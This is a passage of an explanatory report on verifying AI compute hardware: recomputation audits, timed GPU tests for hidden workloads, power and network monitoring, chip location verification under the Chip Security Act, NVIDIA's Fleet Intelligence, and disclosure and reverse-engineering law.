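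| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations, roughly | Very few at 1% false alarms | Usually a few bytes per token or less | Doesn't show which model wrote the text |

The DiFR tests changed every answer in a batch. A provider that cheats on one request in 100 would shift the average much less, and the auditor's chance of catching it would again depend on how many requests the auditor sampled.

Repeating the computation also requires the model's weights. A customer can therefore check a provider that serves an open model, but a company with a secret model can only check itself or admit an auditor under confidentiality. Outsiders can already test providers of open models by requesting answers at temperature zero, where the random seed doesn't matter, but a dishonest provider could run the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

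### Timed puzzles for a suspect GPU

Recomputation doesn't show whether the operator also did work it never declared. An auditor could check how busy the GPU has been, since GPUs count their own activity, but these counts reach the auditor through the operator's computer. Monfared and colleagues point out that someone with administrator rights on that computer can reset, forge or suppress them. NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver is open source, so an operator could build a version that reports false numbers. If the chip signed its counts, they would be harder to forge, but the auditor would have to trust the vendor's firmware and keys, as with attestation.

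Monfared and colleagues instead give the GPU a task and time the answer. If the GPU is secretly doing something else, the answer should come late. They tried four tasks:

| Task | What slows it down | GPU tested |
|---|---|---|
| Find an input whose hash falls below a target | Other work that uses the GPU's memory and computing units | T4 |
| Square large numbers many times, each step starting from the last result | Other work on the general-purpose units | T4 |
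| Solve a puzzle by multiplying large matrices | Other work on the tensor cores | H100 |
| Hash random data that should be in the GPU's memory | Moving that data elsewhere to make room | H100 |

The auditor doesn't have to repeat a matrix multiplication to check the answer. If $C$ is supposed to be the product of $A$ and $B$, the auditor picks a random column of numbers $r$ and tests whether

$$Cr = A(Br).$$

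In exact arithmetic, a wrong product has at most a 50% chance of passing one such test and at most about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. For matrices of 32,768 rows, as in the experiment, five tests need about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. The tests resemble the checksums that AEGIS uses to find faulty GPUs, but here $r$ must be random and secret, or a cheat could choose errors that cancel out.

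All four tasks took longer when a language model ran on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The hash puzzle needs a lot of patience, though. Finding a solution is a matter of luck, and the solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. To notice a 10% slowdown with an 80% chance of success, an auditor would need about

$$\frac{7.84}{0.1^2} \approx 780 \text{ puzzles}.$$

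The memory test is much faster. The researchers stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and asked for a hash at unpredictable times. When the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, and the two sets of timings were easy to tell apart. The test also detected a language model with 72 billion parameters, because the model displaced part of the data.

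Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss hidden work, so the tests' accuracy is still unknown. A late answer shows that the GPU is busy but doesn't reveal what it is doing. The operator could also pass the task to another GPU of the same model, which the researchers consider acceptable for their purpose. The memory test draws little extra power, but it ties up 60 GB of memory that a legitimate AI model might need. The other three tests slow down legitimate work.

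### Counting work from outside the chip

Inspectors can place instruments outside the chip, where its firmware can't change the readings. A power meter can help them estimate how much work the chips did. They would first recompute a sample of the declared jobs, then work out how much electricity all the declared jobs should have used, and compare that figure with the meter's reading.

This comparison has to be very precise to reveal a small secret job. Suppose 10,000 GPUs draw 700 watts each, or 7 megawatts in total. If the operator diverts 1% of them, the secret job uses 70 kilowatts. A 1% error in the meter could hide that, and so could a small error in the estimate of how much power the declared jobs need. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the open research problems, because inspectors would need to know how efficiently a given cluster could have done the declared work. An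 operator that exaggerates how inefficient its software is could use the power the declared work doesn't need for something else.

A network tap copies the data that chips exchange with each other or with the outside. Large training runs need many GPUs that constantly exchange results, so these runs are hard to hide from someone who sees the traffic. Proving from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work is harder, and Baker and colleagues also list this problem as unsolved. Taps also raise a problem of trust, because the operator won't want a foreign device copying its model weights, and the inspector won't rely on a device that the operator built.

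### Two designs for states that distrust each other

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a plan for international agreements, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers work that occupies thousands of advanced AI chips for months. States would have to verify that declared work follows the rules, and also that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centres or in secret ones. The plan has six layers:

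| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what the chips did | Suppliers that one side doesn't trust |
| Network taps | A comparison of traffic with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Sensors such as power meters | A check that the declared work adds up to the total | Needs sensors and a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
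| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence services | Evidence the other side didn't offer | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think each of the six layers, fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. Using all six is safer because a cheat has to get past every one. If each layer had an even chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, a cheat would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping them all.

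However, the first three can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. The last three need relatively little preparation, and with only those, the chance of escape in this example would be 1 in 8. They are also the least independent of one another, because a state that intimidates its engineers weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

The plan still relies in places on devices that both sides have examined and accepted. A design that circulated as a working draft in 2026 tries to avoid this. Its starting point is that two rival states will probably never agree that a complex chip is free of hidden functions, so each should rely only on its own processors:

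1. Glass splitters copy the light in the cables that connect a group of AI chips to the outside. The splitters contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them.
2. The inspector's device turns the copied traffic into hashes. Only the hashes leave the building, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The operator receives a copy of everything the inspector's device sends out, and recomputes the hashes to make sure that nothing else is in it.
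4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on its own premises.
5. Each side has its own computers there to repeat the work, and both check the result before it goes to the inspector.

Even an untrusted GPU can do the heavy calculation in the last step. A small, simple processor that the inspector trusts gives the GPU the inputs but not the result the operator claimed. Without that result, a rigged GPU can't match its output to a false claim, so it can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

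If the operator can reproduce the outgoing traffic exactly, this design offers some protection against leaks, because a chip that added stolen data to its output would cause a mismatch. Exact reproduction requires a record of details such as the batch size, and software that adds numbers in a predictable order. The design also assumes that guards or cameras protect the equipment, that no data leaves by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines, and that a cheat wants to avoid discovery. An operator that refuses to supply data is openly breaking the agreement.

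Splitters and equipment for recording network traffic are already on the market, and the aim is to install the system in existing data centres within weeks or months of a decision. The specialized hashing devices and isolated computers still need to be built and tested against skilled attackers. The draft also leaves out secret data centres, which Baker and colleagues include. To cover those, states would have to track where chips go after they leave the factory.

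### A claim about traces in published weights

A finished model might contain evidence of the hardware used to build it. *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (The Blaze, November 2026) quoted an X post by Will DePue, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI. He claimed to have found "conclusive forensic evidence" that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their newest models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China.

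According to DePue, the evidence is in the weights the companies published. Before training, a program fills a model with random starting values. DePue says that the pattern of these values depends on the type of GPU as well as the seed, and that traces of it survive training. The claim is unconfirmed.

There is some basis for the idea, because a GPU generates random numbers in many parallel threads, and software may divide the work among them differently on different chips. Training changes the starting values but doesn't necessarily erase every trace of them. Still, a search through many seeds and GPU types can produce matches by chance. With 20 GPU types and $2^{32}$ possible seeds, there are about 86 billion combinations. A test that wrongly matches one combination in a billion would produce about 86 false matches for a single model. The test would have to be far stricter, which may be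 possible because a large model has billions of weights to compare.

The best way to test the method would be a blind trial in which independent researchers train models on various GPUs, keep the hardware secret, and see whether the method identifies it. The trial would also need to include models whose starting values came from an ordinary processor or an older model.

Even a reliable method would identify only the GPU that generated the starting values. The rest of the training could have taken place on other chips, and the GPU could have been in a rented data centre outside China. A developer who knows about the method could generate the starting values on a different chip, so the method would work best on models that companies published before they heard of it.

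## Disclosure requirements in law, contracts and licences

Outside checks can catch a wrong result, but an auditor who wants to know why it was wrong, or whether it will happen again, needs information that only the vendor has. The most useful items would be:

- a bill of materials, which lists a product's components with their versions and suppliers;
- a record of what changed in each firmware release;
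- a specification of the chip's arithmetic, including its rounding rules;
- error rates, by product, age and conditions of use;
- the results of security tests;
- a list of every function that lets someone locate, change or disable the chip remotely.

The vendor can disclose different information to different groups. It could publish the arithmetic specification and the list of remote functions with fairly little risk. Customers need to know about firmware changes before installing them, and could receive error rates under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators need the power to demand documents when something goes wrong. Assessors accredited by an official body need the most access, including to source code, because everyone else will rely on their conclusions.

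### European and American rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. If a vendor sells an accelerator in the EU, the Act applies to the chip, its driver and its firmware. It may not apply to a chip that a company builds only for its own data centres, because nobody else can buy it.

Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to draw up a software bill of materials, but only for the top level of components. The list for a GPU's firmware could name an encryption library without naming the other code it uses. Manufacturers must also keep a technical file with a description of the design, an assessment of security risks and test reports. National authorities can request these documents, and further internal ones if they need them to judge the product's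 design or the handling of vulnerabilities. Customers have no right to request them, and the manufacturer decides whether to show customers the bill of materials.

The Act's reporting duties apply from an earlier date, 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. A flaw that only researchers have exploited, as in GPUBreach, doesn't trigger these duties. From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish a description of each vulnerability they have fixed, which should improve on notices that give little more than a version number.

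The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the provider of an AI system, for instance a company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider's technical documentation must describe the hardware the system is meant to run on and list the versions of relevant software and firmware. Naming the GPU model and driver version would probably satisfy this requirement. An assessor could use that information to notice that the deployed chip differs from the tested one, but would learn nothing about how the firmware works. The Act also requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs. It is unclear whether a general-purpose GPU counts as such a component, and even if it does, the Act protects suppliers' trade secrets.

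American rules on component lists are mostly guidance. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials in 2021, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a framework for hardware in 2023. Neither binds a chipmaker unless a customer writes it into a contract. Connected medical devices are an exception, because their makers must give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials that includes commercial software from other companies. The maker of a scanner with a GPU would have to list the driver, but wouldn't need to have seen its source code.

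| Information | Rule that requires it | From whom | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | Cyber Resilience Act, for top-level software components | Chipmaker | EU authorities, on request |
| | US law on connected medical devices | Device maker | FDA |
| Firmware changes | Cyber Resilience Act, for repaired vulnerabilities only | Chipmaker | The public |
| | AI Act, for version numbers only | Provider of a high-risk AI system | EU authorities |
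| Arithmetic specification | None | | |
| Error rates | None | | |
| Security tests | Cyber Resilience Act | Chipmaker | EU authorities, and an assessor if the product needs one |
| Remote-control functions | None requires a list, but the Cyber Resilience Act gives access to design documents | Chipmaker | EU authorities, on request |

None of these rules requires an accelerator vendor to publish its firmware's source code, show it to customers or make its builds reproducible. An EU authority could get closest to the firmware by requesting internal documents, but customers would not see what it received. Neither European law covers a chip's arithmetic or error rates. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security, and the AI Act's accuracy requirements apply to the provider of the AI system, who usually doesn't have the chipmaker's data.

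### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has put more effort into locating accelerators. American export rules bar sales of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers bring them in through other countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled in 2024.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill described in the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster led a companion bill in the House. The text has changed a good deal since. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a version that Huizenga offered in June 2026:

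| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported AI chips | Location verification | A mechanism to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | The same, expressly including on-site audits and attestations by reliable companies |
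| Methods to study for later rules | Protection against tampering, workload verification, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function | Protection against tampering, and anything else the Commerce Secretary considers appropriate |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require them |
| Changes to the chip's hardware | Not mentioned | The Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require them for location verification |

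Workload verification means checking what work a chip does, for example by recomputing samples of it. It would tell the government far more about a customer's business than the chip's location does. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, objected to this part of the study in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* and warned that foreign customers might switch suppliers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets the study of changes to a chip's function as covering deliberate slowdowns and kill switches.

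Huizenga's version only partly meets these objections. It no longer names workload verification, but the Secretary could still study it as another appropriate method. Under the text, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This doesn't forbid a chipmaker to build one, and another clause leaves the Secretary's powers under other laws untouched. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, therefore overstates the provision when it claims that the version explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. Huizenga's version also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they would place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

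### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Supporters' preferred method is a timed signal, or ping. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip answers with proof of its identity, using the same kind of cryptography as attestation. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after a time $t$, the chip can be no farther away than

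$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}, \qquad \text{with } c \approx 300{,}000 \text{ km/s}.$$

A chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that responds that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up.

A late answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. It is also harder to locate a chip precisely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects to locate chips to within about 50 miles (80 km). The formula would then require the answer to arrive within about half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. The server would therefore have to be very close, and the checker would have to know or allow for the signing time. The method also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key to a device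 near the server.

The cost seems manageable. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would be needed, at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to Congress in July 2025 asking for a review of feasibility and standards before any law. Trade associations have also pointed out that many data centres have no outside network connection, but the option of on-site audits answers that objection. The feasibility objection has also weakened. According to ynet, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA representatives had said privately that the company could add location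 tracking to its chips, but avoided committing to it in writing. This is one side's account, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

Whether the software would create new security holes is harder to settle. Supporters say it would use existing attestation channels and could not read the chip's work. They may be right, but customers could check this only if they could read the code. If the vendor puts the new function in closed firmware, a foreign buyer must take one more function on trust. China's regulator cited such a proposal in the H20 dispute, and NVIDIA worries that buyers elsewhere could become suspicious too.

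A ping also reveals a diversion only after it has happened, and can't disable the chip. ynet reports that Foster therefore plans a stricter bill for early 2027, under which a chip would run only with a valid licence. That would be close to a kill switch, which supporters of the current Act say they don't want.

### From a committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. By November the Senate's version contained the Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The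 Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who also said the bills had changed very little. Congress had not yet passed the package or released its text. Eastland reports that the Act would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that it still allows methods other than a ping.

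### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has meanwhile built a monitoring service of its own. When it announced the service in December 2025, NVIDIA described it as optional software with which data-centre operators could watch the health of their GPUs, and repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026 and has three parts:

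- An agent, a small program on the customer's servers, collects data on power, temperature, use, errors and configuration. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code. The agent can only read data, not change the GPU's settings.
- A cloud service that NVIDIA runs receives the data, analyses them and shows the customer a dashboard. NVIDIA's announcement of open source code covers the agent, not this service.
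- NVIDIA's attestation service compares each GPU's measurements with reference values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA offers this for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not for Hopper.

Because the agent is open, customers can check which data leave their servers, but they can't check what NVIDIA later does with the data in the same way. The pass-or-fail result has the usual limits of attestation.

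NVIDIA also plans to gather anonymous data on faults across all installations to predict failures. The data could give NVIDIA some of the failure rates that customers lack. The service would probably miss most silent corruption, because it collects errors that the hardware reports. But the reported errors, broken down by product and age, would still help a hospital choose a GPU. NVIDIA has promised customers reports on their own machines, but has not promised to publish rates for each product.

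NVIDIA's technical description of the service mentions location only as "compute zones", groups of servers that a customer has enrolled at the same site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company had also developed software to estimate a GPU's location from data about the chip and from network delays. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the first version was of little use against smuggling because installing it was voluntary.

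During 2026, NVIDIA began to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware notes that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer at that point. On 30 November 2026, while Congress was investigating whether restricted chips had reached China, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA's press release as saying that customers can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The release describes customers proving where their chips are, rather than a permanent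 feed of locations to the government.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a starting date nor its method for verifying locations, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for customers who refuse. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. NVIDIA also intends to keep inspecting customers' sites, which matters because someone with full control of a server could alter an open-source agent or disconnect it. A signed attestation report would still be hard to forge, but it identifies the chip without showing which building it is in.

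Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act both concern where a chip is and whether it is the chip on the export licence. Neither requires NVIDIA to disclose how the chip works. An inspector might confirm that an H100 is in a particular building in Kuala Lumpur and still have no answer to the question Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA about its readable registers. Location data help a government enforce export rules, but they give a hospital in Kuala Lumpur no further reason to trust the chip and may even give it a reason for distrust.

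### What an auditor may lawfully do

An auditor without the vendor's documents can study the product itself, but a licence may forbid some methods. For example, NVIDIA's 2020 CUDA licence forbade decompiling. How enforceable such a ban is depends on the country.

In the EU, the software directive of 2009 gives lawful users some rights that a contract can't remove:

- They may observe, study and test a program while running it, in order to work out the ideas behind it.
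- They may decompile the parts they need to make another program work with it, if the information isn't readily available. They may not use the results for other purposes.

Users can authorize someone else to decompile for them. But the right exists to make programs compatible, and an audit that only looks for back doors doesn't fit it well. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, even if that means switching off a function. A contract can set conditions for this but can't prohibit correction altogether. A hospital that had found a fault in a library could probably rely on the ruling, but an auditor searching for unknown faults would have a weaker case.

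In the US, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking the technical locks on software. The Library of Congress grants an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, and renewed it in 2024 for three years. The exemption lifts only that ban, so a researcher who has accepted a licence that prohibits reverse engineering may still breach it by breaking a lock. A federal appeals court enforced such a licence in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

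The American law that specifically protects chip layouts allows people to copy them to analyse or teach the techniques they contain, and EU law has a similar exception. A laboratory that buys a GPU may therefore generally photograph its circuits for analysis, but these exceptions do not cover publishing trade secrets that it received in confidence.

| Method | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Running the software and measuring its behaviour | Lawful, whatever the licence says | Usually lawful, but the licence may set limits |
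| Decompiling to find hidden functions | Doubtful, unless it serves compatibility or error correction | The exemption may cover breaking a lock, but a licence can still forbid the work |
| Inspecting the circuits of a purchased chip | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |

Most of the methods that have worked so far are among those with the clearest legal basis, including the timing experiments of Bakita and Anderson and the tests Xie and colleagues used to reconstruct the matrix units' arithmetic. Examining chips under a microscope is also legal but expensive. Decompiling the closed libraries and firmware would fill the largest gap, but it has the weakest legal protection. A vendor could remove this legal doubt without revealing its secrets by promising not to sue people who examine its software in good faith and report flaws privately first.

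### Objections and possible remedies

The trade-secret objection is strong against publishing a compiler's source code but weak against most of the items listed at the start of this section. Researchers have already reconstructed much of the arithmetic specification, so motivated competitors can do the same. A list of remote functions would not reveal how the vendor implemented them. Error rates are more commercially sensitive because a rival could use them in its advertising, and comparing them fairly would require common test conditions.

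Escrow is a possible compromise for source code. With each release, the vendor deposits the code and build tools with a neutral third party, which gives them to an assessor only under conditions set in advance, such as a serious incident or a dispute about a hidden function. Until then, the code stays confidential. But the deposit is useful only if someone has checked that it produces the installed binary. Huawei's incomplete deliveries to the centre in Banbury show how long missing material can go unnoticed.

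Tiered access would give each audience only what it needs and reduce the risk that disclosure helps attackers. An assessor could receive the details of an unrepaired flaw while customers learn only which products it affects and how to protect themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act partly does this: authorities hear of an exploited flaw within a day, and the public gets the full description after the repair. Its main weakness for accelerators is that almost no one besides the authorities gets more information than the public does. Customers have no right to the technical file or to an assessor's report.

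Compliance costs depend on the item. A vendor with an orderly build process can generate a component list automatically, but keeping old documents for every firmware version takes staff, which would burden small chipmakers more than NVIDIA. A rule could start with the cheapest items and apply only to data-centre chips, as Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act does.

Even without a new law, a government or a large cloud company can refuse to buy accelerators that come without a bill of materials, reproducible firmware or permission to audit. Airbus got certification material for AMD's graphics processors because its market required it. NVIDIA's treatment of neoclouds shows how effective such conditions can be, since companies that need its chips have to accept its software. A hospital lacks that leverage but could join a purchasing group or adopt a government's terms.

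So far the US government has mostly used its purchasing power to control where chips come from. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* describes a rule proposed in February 2026 that would stop federal agencies from buying electronics with semiconductors from SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and other companies linked to countries such as China. Congress passed the underlying law out of concern about hardware back doors and malicious firmware. However, the ban is based on who made the chip, and wouldn't require an American vendor to prove that its own firmware is free of malicious code.

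The objection about rival governments is the hardest to answer. If NVIDIA had to show its firmware to American or European inspectors, China could demand the same access as a condition of sale, and its inspectors might pass on what they learned to Chinese chipmakers or intelligence services. Some trade agreements restrict such demands. The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, which doesn't include China, forbids each country to demand source code as a general condition of selling software, but allows regulators to require it for a specific investigation, with safeguards against leaks.

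A vendor could limit the danger of disclosing its code by letting inspectors read it only on the vendor's premises, without taking copies, and by showing them only a few parts, such as the root of trust. Inspectors from a rival state would probably consider this too little, because they couldn't use their own tools freely or be sure of seeing everything. They might still prefer it to having only the vendor's denial.
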